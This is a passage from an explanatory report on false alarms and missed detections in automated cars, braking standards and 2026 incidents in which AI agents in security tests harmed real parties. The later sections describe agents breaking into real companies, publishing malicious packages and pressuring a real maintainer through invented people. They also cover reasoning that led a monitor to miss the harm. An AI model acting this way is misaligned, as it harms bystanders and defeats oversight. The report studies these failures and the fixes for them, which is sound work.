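### From a missed image to an injury

None of the studies of still images measured injuries, and a miss rate is a poor guide to the chance of being hit because a car's camera records many images a second, which gives the software several chances to detect each person. If a detector missed 44 per cent of children in single images, and its misses were independent from one image to the next, it would miss a child in all of ten images about once in 3,700 times (0.44¹⁰).

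However, images taken a fraction of a second apart are not independent, because a child who is small, poorly lit or half hidden in one image is usually still so in the next. Suppose that 40 per cent of children are hard to detect and the detector misses them 90 per cent of the time, while it misses the rest 13 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is still about 44 per cent, but the detector misses about 14 per cent of children in ten images running, compared with one in 3,700 if the images were independent. Li and colleagues used separate images, so their results do not show how long a child stays undetected.

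A child's size also delays detection. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person's height in pixels is 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance. An adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at 35 metres, but a child of 1.2 metres reaches that size only at 24 metres. A detector that needs 50 pixels to find somebody will therefore find the child 11 metres later, which is about 0.8 seconds at 30 mph.

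The consequences depend on speed. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph, so it could stop for the child with some time to spare. From 45 mph it needs 29 metres, so it could stop for the adult if it reacted at once, but it would hit the child. These figures are only illustrative, because many detectors can find people smaller than 50 pixels, but they suggest that the absence of a gap at close range is more reassuring on a slow residential street than on a fast road.

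Many automated cars also carry lidar and radar, which the detectors in these studies did not use, while others rely on cameras alone. Lidar does not need daylight, so it should reduce problems caused by poor lighting, but a child still returns fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance.

On the other hand, Li and colleagues tested relatively easy cases, leaving out children who were mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. A child stepping out from behind a parked car may be both. Their miss rates may exaggerate the danger to a clearly visible child and understate how often a detector misses one who is hard to see.

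### What has reduced the gaps

Wilson and colleagues tested a remedy during training. A detector learns by reducing a total penalty for its errors. The training images contained more than three times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on lighter-skinned people had more influence on the total. The researchers increased the weight of errors on darker-skinned people to two, three, five and ten times its original value.

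Tripling the weight raised the detector's average precision from 51.8 to 53.9 for darker-skinned people and from 54.6 to 55.8 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap fell from 2.8 points to 1.9. With the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 5.1. Average precision counts false alarms, so the detector did not improve simply by drawing more boxes. But the change in the gap is small compared with the differences between training runs, and increasing the weight to ten times brought no further improvement.

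The same technique could give more weight to children. Pathiraja and colleagues mention earlier attempts to reduce the age gap by changing how researchers collect training data. Li and colleagues point out that one of these attempts used a single detector and a small set of images. Extra weight or data would help most if detectors do badly because their training data included few children. If the problem is that children appear too small in the image, a higher-resolution camera would help more, since it would put more pixels on each child.

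Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and increasing their contrast, because detectors did better, and some gaps were smaller, in brighter images. They did not test this. The difference between day and night images is weak evidence that editing would help, because editing a dark photograph cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record, and may amplify noise.

The largest measured improvement came from using a better detector. Replacing PRNet with Cascade R-CNN would cut the miss rate for children from 61.25 per cent to 26.57 per cent, a far larger improvement than Wilson and colleagues got from any of their adjustments for skin tone. But the gap between children and adults would grow from 16.6 to 21.4 percentage points. An engineer who compared only the gaps might choose PRNet, even though it misses more than twice as many children.

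Engineers could also lower the decision threshold for small figures, so that the car slows down for a possible child on weaker evidence than it requires for an adult. This would cause more false alarms, because many of the small shapes that a detector reports with low confidence are signs, bins or reflections. Li and colleagues measured only misses, so their results do not show how many more false alarms there would be for each extra child detected.

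## Braking for people and obstacles that are not there

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows down for an obstacle that is not there. It can injure people in the car or behind it, and it gives companies a reason to delay braking, as Uber did by holding back hard braking for one second.

### Tesla's unexpected braking

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA began investigating why some Tesla cars braked for no visible reason. According to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Owners reported sudden braking at highway speeds, often several times in one drive, while using driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead. The agency estimated that the problem could affect 416,000 cars.

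NHTSA closed the case more than four years later, on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla, or 25,900 without duplicates, which is about one for every 27 cars. The agency found no crashes, injuries or deaths. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA judged the hazard low and took no action against Tesla, but added that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

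Rough arithmetic supports that judgement, at least for cars with an attentive driver. If a Tesla travelling at 70 mph loses 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of both ranges, a driver behind who does nothing gets about 7 metres closer. A driver who was following one second behind, or 31 metres at that speed, then has more than three further seconds to react, but one who was following at 10 metres has only half a second. The Tesla's driver can also end the braking early by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

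Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Two software updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to reduce the braking probably explain part of the fall. But NHTSA noticed that complaints rose when the problem was in the news, so complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked.

### What sensors mistake for obstacles

Many of the Tesla owners described sunny days and shadows on the road. To a camera, a dark shadow across a lane can look like the edge of a solid object, but a shadow returns no radar echo. Tesla stopped using radar in these cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched that change, but it did not conclude that the change caused the braking.

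Radar also produces false alarms. Many car radars measure distance and speed well but height badly, so the echo from a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a vehicle stopped in the lane. A steel plate over a hole in the road also returns a strong echo, although a car can drive over it. Engineers can program the software to ignore echoes from stationary objects, but then it will miss some stopped cars.

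Shadows cause false alarms in cameras and steel plates cause them in radar, so a car can avoid many false alarms by braking only when both sensors report an obstacle. If the camera raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless situations, the radar does so in 1 of every 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will raise one at once in only 1 of every 100,000. But a car that needs both sensors to agree will miss about 6 per cent of real obstacles if the camera misses 1 per cent and the radar misses 5 per cent.

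Pictures of people are hard for a single camera to distinguish from real people because it estimates distance partly from size. A 0.9-metre picture of a person on the back of a van 15 metres ahead looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre man 30 metres ahead. A person's reflection in a shop window is harder still because it also moves like a person.

Other false alarms come from the vehicle's estimate of its own path. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, lists examples of needless braking that include shadows from an overpass and guardrails on a bend. Suppose a truck is rounding a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 45 mph, with a guardrail 3 metres outside its path. In a straight line, the rail is about 35 metres ahead, or 1.7 seconds away. The sensors have located the rail correctly, but software that projects a straight path will predict a crash. NHTSA has been investigating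 false automatic braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023. It has 18 complaints, some involving trucks that stopped completely in their lane.

### Zoox's cars braked for real people

The software in robotaxis from Amazon-owned Zoox made them brake needlessly for people who were really there. NHTSA began investigating in May 2024 after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the cars' hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused an injury.

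Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025, but had already updated it by the previous November. The recall mainly concerned hard braking when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox said the software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". In both situations, the software had detected a real person but misjudged the danger, which has the same effect as a false alarm.

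Braking in response to someone behind the car can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Suppose a Zoox car is travelling at 30 mph and a motorcyclist 20 metres behind is closing at 5 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the motorcyclist will reach the car in four seconds, but if the car brakes at 7 m/s² and the motorcyclist does not slow down, that time falls to 1.8 seconds.

These injuries also limit how low the decision threshold can go. If one needless emergency stop in 1,000 injures a motorcyclist as badly as the car would injure a pedestrian it hit, the threshold can't be lower than about 1 in 1,000, however much the designers want to protect pedestrians.

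NHTSA closed the Zoox case at the end of March 2025, partly because data from Zoox showed that the hard braking had stopped after the update.

### Injuries to test drivers

Needless braking can also hurt people inside the car. Around the end of August 2026, TechCrunch used records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to report on injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) counts 16 of them among Waymo's driving contractors and up to eight at Zoox.

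Not all 24 were false alarms, and none of the press summaries gives the number that involved a false detection. One Waymo car braked hard for children who were in its path, and its test driver needed 175 days off work. Another Waymo reversed unexpectedly, and its steering wheel caught and injured the driver's hand. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

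The other evidence about causes is general. Engadget reported that abrupt braking was the most common cause of injury and that "phantom debris" was often behind it. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard when the software wrongly detected something on the road. One employee said the whole system sometimes shut down, which also made the car brake abruptly. Zoox says it fixed the defect in its recall. Both accounts could be true, because the recall dealt with particular situations involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and the drivers described a broader problem.

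The OSHA records cover employees but not passengers. The press summaries do not relate the injuries to the distance driven, so they cannot show whether hard braking was becoming more or less frequent.

### The freezing robot problem

A machine can also stop when it has detected everything correctly and nothing is in its way. According to Engadget, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that driverless cars often make dangerous stops when they detect harmless objects beside the road. This can happen when the software allows for too many possible movements. If it allows for a cardboard box on the kerb moving like a person, for example, the car may brake because the box could be in the lane within a second.

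Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied an extreme form of this, which they called the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, a robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to cross a hall where people stand 4 metres apart, and it assumes that each of them might walk in any direction at 1.4 metres per second. After one second, each person could be anywhere within 1.4 metres of where they started, so only 1.2 metres between two neighbours is certain to be free. After about 1.2 seconds, that gap is no wider than the robot. If the crossing takes five seconds, the robot can't find a path that is certain to be clear.

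Accepting a little risk does not solve this in a crowd, because small risks add up. If each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of stepping into the robot's path, and they move independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movement more precisely would not remove the main cause of needless stops. Even if a robot knew exactly where everyone would otherwise walk, a dense crowd might leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others make room for them, but a robot that predicts each person separately does not expect people to make room for it. Trautman and Krause instead predicted the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the plan allowed for people adjusting to the robot. They tested this on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, and their method chose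 paths about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better.

This remedy makes it more important to identify people correctly. A robot that mistakes a bollard for a person will drive towards it as if it would step aside, and a person who is looking the other way may not step aside either. Cars also have a smaller margin for error than slow indoor robots, because a car that relies on a pedestrian to move can kill them if they do not.

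Uber's software had the opposite fault, since it assumed that objects labelled "other" would not move. Assuming that every unidentified object might move in any direction would have protected Elaine Herzberg, but it could have left the car unable to move on a busy street. A middle course is to consider only movements that fit the object's recent track.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even very accurate software can brake needlessly far more often than it brakes for real emergencies, because those emergencies are rare. The following rates are invented to illustrate this.

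Suppose that 20 times a day, a driver passes a person or object close enough for the software to check whether an emergency stop is needed. That makes about 7,300 situations a year. If one in 100,000 is a real emergency, the driver meets one about every 14 years. Suppose also that the software brakes in 99 per cent of real emergencies and, by mistake, in one of every 1,000 harmless situations.

In a million situations there are 10 real emergencies, and the software brakes in 9.9 of them on average. It also brakes in about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. It therefore makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time, but about 99 per cent of its emergency stops are needless. The general formula is

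share of stops that are real = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of situations that are emergencies, d is the share of emergencies the software detects and f is the share of harmless situations in which it brakes.

| Harmless situations in which the software brakes | Needless stops per million situations | Share of stops that are real | Needless stops for one driver |
|---|---|---|---|
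| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 7 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 1 every 16 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 1 every 14 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% | 1 every 137 years |

Detecting more emergencies would barely change these shares, since the software already detects nearly all of them. It has to become much better at not braking for harmless things. At one mistake in 1,000, the driver would have seven needless emergency stops a year and would probably stop trusting the system long before it became useful.

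A system whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having. If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds about 0.1 per cent. In the first row of the table, the probability at each stop is about 1 per cent, well above that threshold. Better software could still avoid most of the 1,000 needless stops without missing more emergencies.

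Needless stops this rare are as hard to measure as rare crashes, and a few runs on a test track are not enough. A fleet of 500 cars, each meeting 20 harmless situations a day, would have to drive for a month without a needless stop to confirm a rate below one in 100,000 situations.

### What Standard 127 requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets limits on both failing to brake and braking needlessly. It requires cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) to have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. A car that braked for everything could pass a test that only checked whether it stopped for pedestrians, so the standard also includes tests in which the car must not brake hard.

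The speeds and conditions below come from *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. The tests use dummies as pedestrians, and the car must stop or slow enough not to touch them.

| Test | Car's speed | Light | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the right | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day and dark | Avoid the dummy |
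| Adult runs out from the left | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day | Avoid the dummy |
| Child walks out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h (6–31 mph) | Day | Avoid the dummy |
| Adult stands in the lane | 10–55 km/h (6–34 mph) | Day and dark | Avoid the dummy |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h (6–40 mph) | Day and dark | Avoid the dummy |
| Steel plate lies flat in the lane | 80 km/h (50 mph) | Day | Not brake hard |
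| Two parked cars stand either side of the lane, 4.5 metres apart | 80 km/h (50 mph) | Day | Not brake hard |

In the last two tests, the car must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking, so the standard allows slight braking for a steel plate. Testers can run these tests with adaptive cruise control on, as it was when the Tesla cars braked. A car that lost 15 mph in two seconds, as in the earlier example, would fail because its braking would average 0.34 g.

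The two tests in which the car must not brake hard are much less varied than the pedestrian tests. Neither includes a person or anything that looks like one, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb or a poster. The standard excludes overhead structures from the test track and keeps other objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path. A car could pass both tests and still brake for shadows under a bridge, bins on the pavement or people who do not intend to cross. Among the pedestrian tests, the only one with a child takes place in daylight, although detectors miss children more often than adults.

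Drivers can't switch off a system that brakes too often, because the standard does not allow manufacturers to provide a control for doing so except in a few cases, such as towing a trailer.

### Why the pedestrian tests make false alarms more likely

To pass the pedestrian tests, a car may have to brake before the pedestrian is in its path. In one test, an adult walks out from the right at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), on course to hit them with the middle of its front. To stop in time at 7 m/s², the car must start braking 16.7 ÷ (2 × 7), or about 1.2, seconds before it would otherwise hit them. At that moment the pedestrian is 1.65 metres from the centre of the car's path, which is 0.7 metres outside the path if the car is 1.9 metres wide.

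A person who is about to stop at the edge of the road may look exactly like one who is about to cross. If the car waits to see whether they stop, it will hit those who don't. If it doesn't wait, it will sometimes brake hard for people who were never going to cross. Better prediction of pedestrians' movements reduces these mistakes, but some remain because people can change their minds at the last second. The warning time needed also grows in proportion to speed, so the problem is worse in tests at higher speeds.

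### Industry's objections and the proposed delay

Carmakers have argued that the US standard for automatic emergency braking will cause needless braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers in the United States, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider. In November 2024 the agency clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian and denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called this a "disastrous decision" that would needlessly frustrate drivers (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

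The Alliance sued in January 2025. The following month, the court paused the case at the Department of Transportation's request while the new administration reviewed the rule. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the Alliance objects especially to the requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. It also warns that without major changes the rule will make cars brake unpredictably and might lead manufacturers to withdraw some models.

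On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move most manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency finalises the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change has already happened. The proposal also clarifies how far a car's speed may vary during a test and how testers check that the system detects its own faults.

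NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that cars miss obstacles. In its early tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The industry warns mainly about false alarms. The two problems are linked, because a manufacturer that cannot improve its sensors in time could still pass more of the tests by making its cars brake earlier and on weaker evidence, at the risk of more false alarms. The delay gives manufacturers time to improve the sensors instead, but it does not require them to reduce needless braking, and the two tests for needless braking would stay the same.

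Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, and manufacturers do not improve their cars before they have to, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, spread over many years as people replace their cars. The estimate does not settle the argument about needless braking. NHTSA has asked manufacturers and the public for data on how often these systems brake by mistake and how dangerous that is. A count of needless hard stops per million miles in ordinary traffic would be more useful than more test runs over a steel plate.

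## Software agents that acted on real people during tests in 2026

A software agent has no camera or lidar, but it can also harm someone it has not recognised as a person. In 2026, agents built on language models attacked real companies and tried to manipulate real people during exercises that were meant to involve only fictional ones. Such an agent reads text, writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and starts again, sometimes for thousands of steps. It can cause harm when it mislabels a real company or person as part of the exercise.

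Investigators can read the agent's reasoning, much as the NTSB read the labels in Uber's data. The reasoning is weaker evidence than those labels, because what a model writes does not always reflect what determined its actions. Investigators can also rerun the model from some point in the record, change the information it had, and see whether it acts differently.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

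On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look.

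Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined the first three incidents in depth and added a fourth, from January.

| Model | Who was affected | How its reasoning described them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and its users | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and one security firm's database | Simulated |
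| Internal research model | A company whose systems were on the same network as its target | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's systems, and one person whose details it read | Part of the exercise |

As far as the record can show, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. Its reasoning mentioned a "real website" and 433 real users, and it went on to download their data and delete an account. When researchers stopped the record at various points and asked the model whether the company was real, its answer was yes 89 per cent of the time. When asked about permission, it answered 75 per cent of the time that it had it, usually because it assumed the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The harm came from this assumption about consent, not from a failure to recognise the company as real. Reruns support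 this, since evidence that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model kept engaging with its site (69 per cent of reruns without it, 67 per cent with it). A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

The internal research model came closest to failing to recognise a bystander. The test environment shut down its target after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. After testing at length whether the internet it had found was real, the model concluded that it was a sealed replica and took its target's neighbours for machines set up for other competitors. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic reran the model from that point. The model always stopped within ten steps when Anthropic added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real,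 and never did when the statement was that everything was simulated. With no statement added, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the company was lucky that the model stopped in the original run.

The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times. In 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unconnected with the exercise in 1 per cent of passages, and it never asked whether it had permission.

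### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

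Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. The model had described about 1 per cent of them that way in its reasoning during the run.

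Mistaking the real internet for a simulation does not fully explain the attack. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which its reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without this evidence. It gave up its original route only when a line in the results explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

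Mythos 5 mislabelled real systems as simulated, but it was also willing to act on them when it had reasoned that they might be real. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave a weak hint of this too, picking up a signal that the environment was real in 44 of 234 steps where the model had reasoned that it was simulated. Anthropic warns that these tools can invent explanations.

Anthropic's account changed as this evidence came in. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and that Claude believed the systems were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic also told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration"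 and later retreated from this. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The British test and the open-source maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

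In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It apparently mistook the project for one connected to its task, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainers did not accept it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and AISI found no real-world harm. The attempt failed because people were careful, and no technical barrier would have stopped it.

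AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent at one point concluded in its reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real". It still seems to have mistaken the developers for part of the scenario.

When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The denial does not show that the agent knew the people were real, because an agent trying to win a game would also lie to the game's characters.

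Anthropic found the same split when it built simulated versions of these incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after describing both as real.

Another of Anthropic's tests used live websites. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which cites Bloomberg, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted 20 US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip from a supposed witness to an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out opening accounts and buying things but did not properly restrict it from submitting forms. Anthropic discovered this only in late September. The tip is not evidence of whether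 the model thought the police were part of the test, because it would have read the same either way.

### Why an agent might assume that everything is simulated

These models had reasons to expect a simulation. Anthropic's prompt told them they were in one, and such exercises often include realistic details. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulated, and the company says this may bias its models towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was not real, which was true in training.

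Suppose that 99 of every 100 settings an agent has encountered were simulated, and that it has no other information about the next one. It should then give a 1 per cent chance that the next setting is real. If it then sees a clue that is ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one, the odds that the setting is real rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. The agent can still reasonably say that it is probably in a simulation.

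A second independent clue of the same strength raises the chance to about 50 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent. An agent that dismisses each clue and returns to 1 per cent before considering the next will never get past 9 per cent. Uber's software lost evidence in a similar way when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs that the internet was real, though many of them were not independent.

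The 99 in 100 figure also describes training, whereas people use released agents mostly on real websites, files and companies. An agent that carries its training experience over unchanged will therefore start from the wrong probability, as a pedestrian detector does when people are more common on the road than in its training images.

### Applying the decision threshold

Even if 1 per cent is the correct probability, the threshold formula implies that the agent should hold back if harming a real target would be at least 99 times as bad as losing the exercise. Under the formula, the agent should hold back when the probability that the target is real is at least F / (F + M), where F is now how bad it is to hold back from a simulated target and M is how bad it is to harm a real one.

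Suppose that harming a real target is 1,000 times as bad as losing an exercise, and that one setting in 100 has a real target. Over 100 settings, an agent that always goes ahead harms one real target, which is about ten times as bad as the 99 exercises lost by an agent that always holds back. With that ratio, an agent should treat every target as real unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the target is simulated.

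Mythos 5 should have stopped, even by its own estimate of the chance that its target was real. When researchers asked one rerun of the model for that estimate, it answered 5 per cent. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if the harm is less than 19 times as bad as abandoning the step. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, which raises the limit to between 49 and 99 times. But breaking into a stranger's database is surely worse than that, compared with leaving one exercise unfinished.

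How sure an agent must be that its situation is simulated depends on what it is about to do. Reading a public web page does almost no harm even if the site is real, so the agent can do it on weak evidence that the site is simulated. Publishing malicious software or deceiving a person requires near certainty.

### Would cautious agents make tests useless?

Developers run these exercises to find out what an attacker could do with a model. If the model treats every target as real and refuses to attack, they don't find out, and may release something dangerous. F is then larger than the loss of one exercise, and it grows as needless refusals become routine, just as it does for a car that brakes needlessly every few seconds. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, a model that refused every exercise would have spoiled about 141,000 tests to prevent six break-ins.

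An agent can treat its targets as real without refusing to attack them. Human security testers attack real systems every day with the owner's permission, and an agent could do the same by attacking only the machines its instructions name. This would interrupt few tests, since the agent would stop only where the exercise had gone wrong. The agent also wouldn't have to judge whether its surroundings were real, which the models did badly. The reruns with Opus 4.7 support this approach, since a clear prohibition stopped that model when evidence of a real company did not.

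An agent still has to keep to its limits throughout a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when researchers reminded it which systems were in scope just before its next step, but in 40 per cent when there were three steps between the reminder and the action. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and the model usually pursued it. The list of permitted targets can also be ambiguous, as it was when a fictional company and a real one shared a name.

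Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, would be more informative if the model treated every setting as real, because it would then have no reason to act differently in a test. The results are currently hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 31 and 33 per cent of the simulated exercises, far less often than Mythos 5, and only when they correctly described the environment as simulated in their reasoning. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

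### What the developers changed

Anthropic now tells its testing partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that has been told it has no access but finds a working connection may conclude that the connection is fake, whereas an instruction would still apply. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), partners should also name the permitted targets in every prompt, cut off the internet by default, and check beforehand that each exercise can be solved. Agents whose target is missing tend to look for another one, as three of the four models did.

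AISI is making similar changes. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It will now require a specific justification for that access and control which parts of the network agents can reach. It is also adding checks that tasks are solvable. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the limits in runs without that fault.

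Anthropic has also expanded training on deliberately impossible tasks, which reward the model only for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without, and released the one without because staff found it more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

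Both organisations are adding monitors that can stop a run in progress. Anthropic tested several of its existing monitors on the records of the incidents. One that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The filters on Anthropic's public products were too sensitive, flagging more than 40 per cent of the steps in each of three incidents, including many before the model had reached the internet. They would have prevented the harm but also stopped the legitimate exercises, so Anthropic leaves them off in these tests. It says that its new live monitors, which look for attempts to leave the test environment, catch the behaviour reliably.

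## What a wrong list of agents does to a penalty that protects their options

The fixes that followed the 2026 incidents were mostly instructions about what an agent must leave alone. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, researchers have also tried to build concern for bystanders into the reward by penalising the program for reducing their options. Such a penalty protects only the people whom the designers or the machine's software have counted.

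### The formula

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider a machine that finishes its task and leaves the world in some state, in which other agents then act. Until the last step, the machine receives only the reward for its own task, r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. At the last step, its reward is

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the machine leaves the world. V is a value function, which gives each state a number for how well somebody could do from there on. P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes somebody's prospects, and Σ adds up the results for every V in a set that the designers supply. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α₂ sets how much weight the machine gives to others compared with its own task, with α₂ = 0 giving them none.

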